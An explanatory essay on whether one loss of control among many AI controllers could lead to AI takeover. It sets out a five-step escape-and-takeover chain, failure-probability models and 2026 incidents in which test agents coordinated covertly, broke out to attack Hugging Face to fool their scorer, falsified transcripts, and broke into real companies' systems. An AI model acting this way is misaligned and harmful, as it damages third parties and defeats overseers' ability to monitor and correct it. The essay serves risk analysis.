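# Whether One Loss of Control Among Many AI Controllers Could Lead to AI Takeover

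## The claim, step by step

Loss of control is a term from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It means that an AI is acting against the direction of the people who run it, and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Much of the research on this problem concerns one company and one AI. But many companies and governments are building powerful AI at the same time, which raises the question of whether it is enough for nearly all of them to keep control to prevent an AI takeover.

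Some people who work on AI safety fear that AI takeover could follow even if only one of many groups loses control of its AI. Suppose a thousand groups each run a powerful AI, and all but one keep theirs under control. The fear is that the one uncontrolled AI could make itself more capable, get onto machines that nobody can shut down, and eventually overpower the other 999 groups and their AIs. That would be an AI takeover because AI systems that answer to nobody would hold so much power that humans could no longer remove them. The one-in-a-thousand rate is an illustration with no measurement behind it, and the true rate could be far higher or lower.

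The claim is easier to judge as a chain of five steps:

1. One of many controllers loses control of its AI.
2. That AI improves itself.
3. It escapes.
4. It survives and grows.
5. It defeats the other controllers and their AIs.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, recommended this way of thinking in a 2023 list of questions and answers on AI risk. He found it more useful to ask about well-defined events that could lead in sequence to catastrophe than to guess the chance of catastrophe directly. Listing the steps also makes clear how much must happen for a loss of control to end in takeover. If step 1 has happened, and each later step has an even chance once the steps before it have happened, the chain completes only one time in sixteen. Even odds may be too low for the last steps, because an AI skilled enough to escape has already shown much of the skill it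 would need to survive and attack. Each new loss of control also gives the chain another chance to complete.

### What each step involves

A *controller* is a company, government or other group that runs a powerful AI and can direct, correct and shut it down. The *failure rate* is the probability that a given controller loses control over a stated period. A rate of one in a thousand per year is about ten times as high as one in a thousand per decade. The failure rate doesn't directly measure how often a model misbehaves. If a company runs millions of tasks and its model ignores instructions in one out of a thousand, this will happen constantly, but the company may still catch and correct every case. In a *correlated failure*, several controllers lose control together because they share a model, a method or a weakness. The remaining controllers then face much worse odds than if one uncontrolled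 AI were up against 999 controlled ones.

Ritika Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do, and that nobody can contain or control what they cannot see. A controller could therefore be partway through step 1 without knowing it.

After step 1 there may be a *rogue AI*, meaning an AI that acts outside the direction of any controller, whatever the cause. The chain does not require malice or rebellion. An AI that misread an instruction could end up working towards the wrong end with nobody able to stop it, and the consequences would not depend on whether it had anything like a motive. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for clickbait and obscures more important issues, which is a fair complaint if "rogue"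 is taken to imply malice or rebellion.

*Self-improvement*, in step 2, means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, including its own successors. Controllers have good commercial reasons to use their AIs for this work, so the step may be well under way before anyone loses control. Its speed depends partly on *compute*, the chips and running time available for training and running AI. It also depends on the *returns to research*, written *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in effectiveness for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Doubling that effort makes the software four times as effective if *r* is 2, but only about 1.4 times as effective if *r* is 0.5. A rogue AI would also face a problem like its controller's, since a more capable successor might not pursue the same goals.

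Steps 2 and 3 can come in either order. An AI that improves itself first can use its controller's chips, which are probably far more than it could steal, but it has to do so while its controller is watching. An AI that escapes first has nobody watching it but has very little hardware.

The AI might also never leave its controller's data centre. An AI that does a company's research or runs its computer systems could act from inside, for instance by tampering with the training of the next model while continuing its assigned work. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares this to the problem of employees who abuse their position, and describes a trusted AI insider that causes harm to achieve its goals. This route makes step 3 unnecessary and removes much of the difficulty of step 4, because the controller still pays for the electricity.

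Step 4 otherwise depends on resources. An AI outside its controller's reach needs chips to run on, a way to pay for or take them, and a way to keep them when people come looking. Step 5 requires a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to defeat all rivals combined, not just any one of them.

### Breakout and escape

News reports in 2026 often confused two very different events. In a *breakout*, an AI leaves its restricted environment, but its weights stay on its controller's machines. The *weights* are the numbers, fixed in training, that make up a model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. After a breakout, an AI may reach other people's computers over the internet and do real damage there, but its controller can still stop it by switching off the hardware it runs on.

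In an *escape*, a working copy of the AI runs on machines that its controller cannot shut down. To stop it, somebody has to find the machines, persuade or compel their owners to act, and confirm that no other copies exist. Step 3 of the chain is an escape in this sense, and a breakout is at most a move towards one.

The best-known case shows how the meanings of these words shift. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that two of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, during a hacking test. The models had found a way out of their test environment and onto the internet. Headlines spoke of AI "escaping" and "going rogue", but Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* disputes that reading.

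Oliver Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, used the same attack to distinguish four types of activity: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He warned that without clear distinctions people talk past each other, and may overreact to some things and underreact to others. Breaking in is unauthorised access to somebody else's systems, by technical means or trickery, and human criminals do it every day. An AI can break in without breaking out if its controller has already given it internet access. The models that attacked Hugging Face did both. Sourbut judged that breaking in and breaking out had already happened by October 2026, while full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical but were perhaps not far off. So the incidents bear mainly on the early part of the chain. They are evidence that AIs can get past barriers, but much weaker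 evidence that one could keep running beyond its controller's reach.

With an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download, the difference between breakout and escape almost disappears, because copies already run on machines that the developer cannot shut down. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio pointed out that such models speed up research (his own group relies on them) and spread power more widely, but that nobody can prevent bad actors from using them, since a user can delete lines of code meant to keep the model safe. A copy on a stranger's server is not rogue as long as the stranger directs it, but the stranger has become a controller, so releasing the weights of a powerful model could turn one controller into thousands.

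### Different starting points

One version of this worry, in Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023), starts with a single user or developer who creates a rogue AI, on purpose or by accident. In the deliberate case, instructions for building such a system become widely available, and one or a few genocidal people follow them. In the accidental case, a military building AI agents for cyberwar, or a company competing for market share, gives its AI more autonomy to make it stronger, and the AI then pursues its assigned goal in ways nobody intended. Bengio added that knowing how to build a safe superintelligent AI would not be enough, because it is unclear how to stop other people from building an unsafe one.

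In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) considered a world where some AIs slip out of control while other powerful AIs behave well. He argued that in many scenarios the good AIs would fail to stop the bad ones. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, considered AIs that do exactly what their owners want. He expected the number of obedient, self-improving AIs to keep growing until somebody ruthless used one to cause a disaster.

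In Herd's scenario, the AI obeys and the danger comes from the person giving the orders, so there is no loss of control. The scenario has much in common with the other two, including the worry about numbers and the question of whether defenders could cope. But better methods of control would not help against it, and might even make the ruthless owner's AI more dependable. Deliberate misuse therefore belongs outside the five-step chain. The one awkward case is someone who builds an AI and releases it to act on its own, answering to nobody, as in the deliberate half of Bengio's account. This begins as misuse but results in a rogue AI, and from then on it follows the same path as an accident.

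### How experts define the risk, and where they disagree

The broadest survey of expert opinion is the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. The report reserves "loss of control" for scenarios where one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is a much higher bar than step 1. A company that needs a day to shut down a misbehaving AI has lost control for that day, but this would not qualify because the company regains control at little cost. The chain meets the report's definition around steps 3 and 4, once copies run where nobody can easily reach them. The report also sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose the ability to steer.

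Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control. The AI must have sufficient capabilities, such as evading oversight, planning over long periods and copying itself to new hardware. It must be inclined to use them harmfully, either because someone instructs it to or because its training gave it goals its developers did not intend. People must also deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI with access to cloud computing accounts has opportunities that a customer service chatbot does not.

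Experts disagree about all three. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others think catastrophe implausible, because they expect that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The argument from monitoring is weaker when there are many controllers than when there is one. If monitoring works at 999 of 1,000 controllers, an AI could still escape control at the last one, so a sceptic who relies on monitoring needs it to work at every controller, or needs something else to stop the AI at a later step. The argument from capabilities does not have this weakness, because if no AI can do what steps 3 to 5 require, it makes no difference how many controllers fail.

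In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would allow loss of control as they defined it. AI agents still failed on longer tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. This judgement came before the incidents of summer 2026. They also noted that the length of task an agent can complete on its own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such judgements quickly become outdated.

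### One against 999

Suppose there are a thousand controllers of equal size and one loses control of its AI. The obvious objection to the whole claim is that the other 999, whose AIs still work, should easily beat the rogue one. The rogue AI starts with at most a thousandth of the compute, and it loses most of that as soon as its controller cuts the power. The others have the remaining 99.9%, along with money, police forces and armies, and they can buy chips openly. Their AIs are as capable as the rogue one, so they should be able to anticipate any plan it makes. Every human society likewise contains dangerous people, and the rest of the population mostly manages to restrain them.

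The claim can be true only if something in that picture is wrong. The controllers might be very unequal, and the one that loses control might be the leader, with a large share of the compute. A small early lead might widen if each round of self-improvement speeds up the next. The other 999 might share the flaw that made the first lose control, or the rogue AI might spread from one controller's systems to the next.

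The *offence–defence balance* might also favour the attacker. This balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the underlying difficulty as a "many-to-one" problem, because an attacker needs only one of the many weak points that a defender has to secure. If an attack takes a thousandth of the resources needed to stop it, a defender with a thousand times the attacker's resources has only just enough.

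Finally, to use their resources, the 999 must notice the rogue AI, agree about what they are seeing, and give their own AIs enough freedom to respond as fast as the attack. Byrnes lists people's lack of trust in good AIs among the reasons such AIs could fail as defenders. Reluctance to give AIs that freedom would often be sensible, because a controller that does so raises its own chance of losing control.

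## From a small failure rate to a failure somewhere

Step 1 of the chain requires only one controller to lose control of its AI. A failure rate that seems reassuring for one controller may therefore not be reassuring for the whole group.

### The chance of at least one failure

Write *p* for the failure rate and *n* for the number of controllers. It is easiest to begin with the chance that nobody fails. Each controller keeps control with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose the failures are independent, so that a failure at one controller makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all *n* keep control is then 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

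1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 0.001 per controller per year (still only an illustration), the formula gives these results:

| Controllers | Period | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 year | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 10 years | 0.5 | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 1 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 1 year | 5 | 99.3% |

For the 50 controllers the exponent is 500, because each of them has to get through ten separate years.

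If each of a thousand controllers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year, the average is one failure, but there is a 36.8% chance of none, a 36.8% chance of exactly one and a 26.4% chance of two or more. If any controller fails that year, there is about a 42% chance that more than one does, so a scenario with a single rogue AI against 999 others is too simple.

When the average number of failures is well below one, the chance of at least one is roughly *n* times *p*, and halving either number halves the risk. When the average is five or ten, the chance is close to 100%, and halving *p* barely changes it. Safety improvements can therefore look useless for a long time before they start to reduce the risk noticeably. To keep the yearly chance of any failure among 1,000 controllers down to 1%, each would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000, a hundredth of the illustrative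 rate.

### What to count, and over what period

The formula doesn't specify what *n* counts. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), an analysis of AI development as a coordination problem, describes the number of independent actors as large and growing, but acknowledges that it chose to count developers, deployers and states together. The result depends heavily on what is counted. The yearly chance of at least one failure is 0.5% for five leading developers and 63.2% for a thousand companies that deploy their models. For a million running copies, failure would be practically certain if each copy had the same yearly rate, but there is no reason why it should. Changing the unit without changing the rate is probably the easiest way to get a misleading result from the formula.

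In July 2026, for example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. That is about one run in 23,500, but one developer out of the one counted. Neither figure is a rate of loss of control, because a break-in is not in itself a loss of control.

For the five-step chain, it makes sense to define a controller as whoever can actually shut the AI down. If a thousand businesses use a model that runs on its developer's machines, the developer can cut all of them off, so there may be only one controller. If all of the businesses have downloaded the weights, there are a thousand. The value of *n* therefore depends on how developers distribute their models as well as on how many developers there are.

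The chance of a failure also depends on the length of the period. If the failure rate stays constant, some controller will eventually fail. But if the rate started at 0.001 and halved every year, the chance that any of 50 controllers ever failed would stay below 10%. Much of the disagreement about step 1 is over whether methods of control will improve faster than AI becomes harder to control.

### When failures come together

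The assumption of independence is hard to defend. Suppose instead that all 1,000 controllers run the same model in the same way, so that either all of them lose control or none do. The chance of any failure then falls from 63.2% to 0.1%, the same as for a single controller. The average number of failures is still one, because there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand failures. But any failure would leave nobody with a working AI to respond to it.

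Nuclear engineers call this problem common-cause failure. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has its analysts look for groups of components that are alike in manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because similar parts tend to fail together. *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the engineering software company PTC, describes the simplest way to calculate the risk. The model separates individual failures from those with a common cause, and assumes that the common cause disables every component at once.

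Suppose that 0.0001 of each controller's failure rate, a tenth of the total, comes from a shared cause and the other 0.0009 is independent. The chance that no controller fails is 0.9999 × 0.9991^1,000, or 40.6%, so the chance of at least one failure is 59.4%, hardly lower than before. But the chance that all 1,000 fail together rises from one in 10^3,000 with fully independent failures to one in 10,000.

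The shared cause accounts for more of the takeover risk if 999 working AIs would beat a lone rogue AI nearly every time. If total failure always ends in takeover and an individual failure does so less than about once in 9,000 times, most of the takeover risk in this example comes from the shared cause, even though it makes up only a tenth of the failure rate.

Ignorance about *p* has a similar effect. Suppose current control methods are equally likely to work almost perfectly everywhere or to fail at a rate of 0.002 everywhere. The average rate is still 0.001, but the chance of at least one failure among 1,000 controllers drops to 43.2%, and nearly all of that chance comes from the case where the methods fail at the higher rate. Since nobody has measured *p*, anyone who puts a single best guess into the formula will tend to overstate the chance of at least one failure and understate the chance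 of many at once.

The closest thing to a test of how correlated real failures would be came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during security tests. One outside firm, Irregular, had run the tests for all four. Its spokesperson blamed "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" for the first three companies' incidents (Martin 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later confirmed that Google's involved the same problems (Sabin 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The models had internet access that they were not supposed to have.

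Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, pointed out how much this changes the meaning of the events. Four labs independently losing control of four models would be a story about what the models can do, but one badly configured test environment is a story about managing suppliers. Somebody who counts four independent failures among a handful of leading developers will conclude that *p* is enormous. Somebody who counts one shared cause learns less about *p* and more about correlation. (The attack on Hugging Face, a true breakout, was a separate case.)

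The models behaved differently despite the shared cause. Google's model stopped once it realised that it had accessed real companies, Sabin reported, but Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic later simulated that situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models about 30% of the time. So the assumption that a common cause makes all models fail together looks too strong, at least for this kind of mishap.

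Research on ordinary mistakes also suggests that models from different companies are less independent than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback, and similar underlying designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. If that continues, failures could become more correlated as their potential consequences become more serious.

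The right kind of variety does seem to help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models produce text by checking how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers when it processed them together. Pairs that differed more were less likely to choose the same wrong answer, on all ten families of test questions. The effect was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for the meaning of the answers and the models' capability. When the researchers chose groups of five models for this variety and let them vote, the groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

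A wrong answer in a quiz is very different from a loss of control, and Tieman and Markou left AI agents to future work. The results make it implausible that failures are fully independent, but they don't show whether the shared part of the failure rate is a tenth, a half or nearly all of it.

### When controllers are unequal

Real controllers also differ in how likely they are to fail and in how much their failure would matter. The formula can easily account for the first difference by multiplying together each controller's own chance of keeping control, instead of multiplying 1 − *p* by itself. Because of the second difference, the chance of a serious failure is more useful to know than the chance of any failure.

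Suppose that ten leading controllers own nearly all the compute and are careful enough that each has a failure rate of 0.0001. The other 990 have a rate of about 0.00101 each, which keeps the average at 0.001. The chance that at least one controller fails is still 63.2%, but the chance that at least one of the ten leaders fails is only 0.1%. If only a leader's AI is capable of the later steps in the chain, the 63.2% figure overstates the relevant risk by a factor of about 630.

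The leaders may not be safer than the other controllers. They can afford more security staff and better monitoring, but they also run the most capable AIs, which are presumably the best at getting around that monitoring. They also have the most to gain from letting an AI do research with little supervision. If the ten leaders each had a failure rate of 0.01, the chance of at least one failure among them would be 9.6%. A failure at a weak controller could still matter if it spread to a stronger one.

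Bengio worries most about an extreme version of this inequality, in which somebody finds a better algorithm, runs it at the scale that large AI projects already use, and gets a system far more intelligent than any other. The people in charge of it would then have "something like dynamite in their hands". The number of other controllers would hardly affect step 1, because only a failure to control that system would count. Competition could still raise the risk in another way, since every change of leader puts new people in charge of an unfamiliar system.

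### Learning from failed attempts

The formula also assumes that nobody reacts when a system misbehaves. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) considers a single developer that runs many AI systems, each of which might cause a catastrophe by itself. It calls 1 − (1 − p)^n a naive model of the overall risk, partly because a developer that catches one system trying something dangerous will change how it treats all the others.

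They considered a strict policy, under which the developer withdraws all its AI systems after the first clear and competent attempt and keeps them offline until it has made a fresh case that they are safe. A catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before the developer catches any. Say that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, gets caught with probability *c*, and otherwise fails without anyone noticing. Unnoticed failures change nothing, so what matters is whether a success or a catch comes first. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a success comes first is:

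s / (s + c)

The number of AI systems now matters only because it affects whether any of them makes an attempt. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed and the developer catches the other 99%. If the developer didn't react, a hundred attempts would give a 63.4% chance of at least one success. Under the strict policy, the chance is 1%. That figure depends heavily on detection. If 1% of attempts still succeed but the developer catches only 4% and misses the other 95%, the chance under the strict policy rises to 20%.

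Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons why even this may be too optimistic. An AI that fails unnoticed may learn how the safeguards work and do better next time, so the researchers suggested giving AIs some practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed. Many AIs might also act at the same moment, which would leave no time to react after the first one is caught.

The argument is weaker for a thousand controllers than for one developer, because a developer can withdraw all its own systems but nobody can withdraw the systems of every controller. The other controllers have to hear about the attempt, believe that it applies to them and accept the disadvantages of responding when their competitors may not.

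The 2026 incidents give some support to both sides. Anthropic found its first three cases in a review that it launched because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, according to SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure*. It then improved its monitoring, hardened its test environments and set new requirements for outside testers. The naive formula leaves out this kind of learning. But Google's incidents took place in May, Irregular told the companies about the problem in late July, and their public disclosures came out over seven weeks, as Constantin reported. Another break-in by a Claude model happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed the relevant records and it discovered the break-in only in August, so no one could learn from it for seven months.

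### Bengio's poll

Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, turned similar reasoning into a poll for AI and policy experts. It asks for four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation does not change in any relevant way:

- **PA:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **PB:** if so, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
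- **PC:** if so, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
- **PD:** if either of those things happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The approximate risk of catastrophe is then:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle factor is the at-least-one formula again, applied to two routes to disaster instead of *n* controllers. Multiplying 1 − PB by 1 − PC gives the chance that neither happens, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one does. The last factor is the chance that the defences fail. If all four probabilities are 50%, the product is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19%. Bengio recommended averaging the product over a range of plausible values, because nobody knows the probabilities for sure.

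PC comes closest to step 1 of the chain, while PB mostly covers deliberate misuse. The term 1 − PD combines everything that happens afterwards, including escape, survival and the contest with other AIs, so two people who agree on the first three probabilities could still reach very different answers.

The number of controllers doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects PB and PC because both are defined by what "someone" does, and more people with access means more chances that one of them does it. Bengio remarked that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. Whether that is true depends on the starting number of controllers. For PC alone, if each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the event, going from 1,000 controllers to one cuts the probability from 63.2% to 0.1%, a reduction of about 630 times, which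 fits the remark. The same thousandfold restriction from a million controllers to 1,000 cuts it only from practically 100% to 63.2%.

The remark holds if the average number of failures before the cut in controllers is around one or lower. With a failure rate of one in a million, going from a million controllers to 1,000 would give the same drop from 63.2% to 0.1%. So the value of restricting access depends on the unmeasured *p* and on whether fewer controllers would weaken the defences and lower PD.

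### The unilateralist's curse

A separate argument about large numbers concerns actions that controllers take on purpose and with good intentions, rather than accidents they were trying to avoid. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagined twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen judge that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but the other disagrees and releases the particles, which affects the whole world.

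Bostrom and colleagues model a group in which every actor wants what is best for everyone and acts only if it believes the action would do more good than harm. Each actor's estimate of the action's value contains a random error, as likely to be too high as too low. If the action is in fact harmful, most actors will see this, but the one with the highest estimate may not, and the harm occurs if even one actor goes ahead. The outcome therefore depends on the actor who most underestimates the danger, a problem they called the unilateralist's curse.

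The formula is the same as for accidents, but *p* is now the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful action for a good one. If the harm is as large as the typical error (one standard deviation), *p* is about 16%, and the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 58% with five. If the harm is three times the typical error, *p* falls to 0.135%, close to the illustrative rate for accidents. With a thousand actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is still 74%.

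For AI, the action might be releasing the weights of a dangerous AI or letting an AI run its own research without human review. Real controllers also compete for money and power, which would probably make the problem worse, but the model leaves this competition out.

The mathematics is the same but the remedies are different, because the curse comes from a mistaken belief. Actors can share what they know or put the decision to a vote. They can also correct for the curse without talking to each other, by asking why everyone else has held back and demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate of the action's value is above zero, but each of four actors should wait until its estimate is one standard deviation above zero. None of these remedies would help a controller whose monitoring software has a bug, because it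 can lose control even if its beliefs about the danger are accurate.

The two problems can also combine. A controller that goes ahead with something the others have rejected has probably underestimated the danger, so it has probably also prepared less for it. Its failure rate is therefore likely to be higher than the group's average.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raised the objection that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the war in Vietnam when most of his colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. They answered that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. A later reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse"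 Is Mostly Good*, supports the objection. The objection is strongest when people can undo bad decisions and keep the benefits of good ones. It is much weaker for a decision that could put an AI beyond anyone's control.

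## How often controllers have lost control so far

The calculations above use an invented failure rate. Measuring the real rate would require knowing how many controllers have run powerful AIs, for how long, and how often they lost control. The number of losses is the hardest to find out, because controllers may not notice or report them. The available evidence is a handful of incidents that became public in the summer of 2026 and some laboratory experiments.

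In each incident, the controller could have switched the AI off. In most, the controller did so late or not at all, because it didn't know anything was wrong. So the incidents count as losses of control, but only minor ones.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit security flaws in software. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working by itself through many steps. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a secret string of characters, the "flag", as proof. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar scale that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. Its paper *The Hugging Face incident and the road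 ahead* (2026) attributes most of the harmful activity to the research model.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate. But they could all install software from the same internal server. The trouble started on 8 May, two months before the attack, when an agent in training tried to get onto the internet through that server. It needed online documents to fill in a spreadsheet. The attempt failed. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and added their own, until the server became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used it to reach the internet.

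OpenAI had several chances to see how serious this was. One of its teams noticed some of the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 4 July heavy use by the agents crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, before the people leading the response understood that the agents had been working together.

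By the next day the agents had a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

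On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet and posted them for the others. Agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. By 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Some agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

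Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests. It connected the two events on 20 July and announced its role the next day. By then the attack had been over for about a week, and nobody at OpenAI had ended it. Wijk and colleagues found that activity dropped on 12 July because many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified. The attack had also turned up little that the agents could use.

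This was a breakout rather than an escape, because the agents sent commands to other people's machines while the models ran on OpenAI's hardware. When a run ended there, that agent stopped. In its statement, OpenAI does not mention any copy of the weights leaving the company.

The agents apparently did all this to pass a test. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in ExploitGym. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into their targets, but their reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got the flags. They broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the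 scorer didn't check this, so the agents already had answers that would have passed.

This is an extreme case of *reward hacking*, in which an AI gets a good score in a way that its developers did not intend. It is less clear whether the agents were also seeking power. Some set aside their own tasks to gain access and collect credentials because these might be useful to the group. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores, to get information for the rest. A common argument in AI safety is that access and resources help with almost any goal, so an AI could pursue power without valuing it for its own sake. The agents' behaviour fits that argument on a small scale, although their aim was still to pass the test.

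More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. A few agents refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The outside investigators could see only part of this. They spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover the earlier events in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own network. Their data lacked a small fraction of the agents' communications. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages falsified by the agents under investigation. In the cases they saw, the purpose was to fool the scorer, not people,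 but the falsified passages still make the transcripts a less reliable record of what happened.

### Break-ins by Claude, Muse Spark and Gemini

In the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, the models broke into real systems, but none of the incidents was an escape. Irregular's configuration error let the models reach those systems without having to get past a barrier.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents, which took place in seven test runs. In each run Claude had to find a flag belonging to a fictional target, and its instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three, and the company added the fourth in September:

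- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded the malicious software package described earlier. It needed an email account to do this, and a phone number to get the email account, so it tried to find money to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
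- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January, after it had tried to abort its task and found that it couldn't.

In July Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making the AI pursue the goals its developers intend). The models had wrong information and treated real companies as part of a simulation. By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it kept attacking in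 most of the re-runs.

In its revised diagnosis, Anthropic attributed the behavior to recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had pursued goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it was doing. The behavior closest to seeking power in any of these runs was Mythos 5's search for money to pay for a phone number.

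Much less is public about Meta's case. The company disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw at another company. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. It told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much like those in the earlier incidents, and promised a full account. These details don't show whether the model had recognised its target as real.

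Google's three cases look the mildest. Sabin reported that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login credentials in a public repository in the other two. As with Opus 4.7, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Gemini stopped when it identified its mistake, so the cases show little sign of recklessness and none of power-seeking.

### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a different kind of incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

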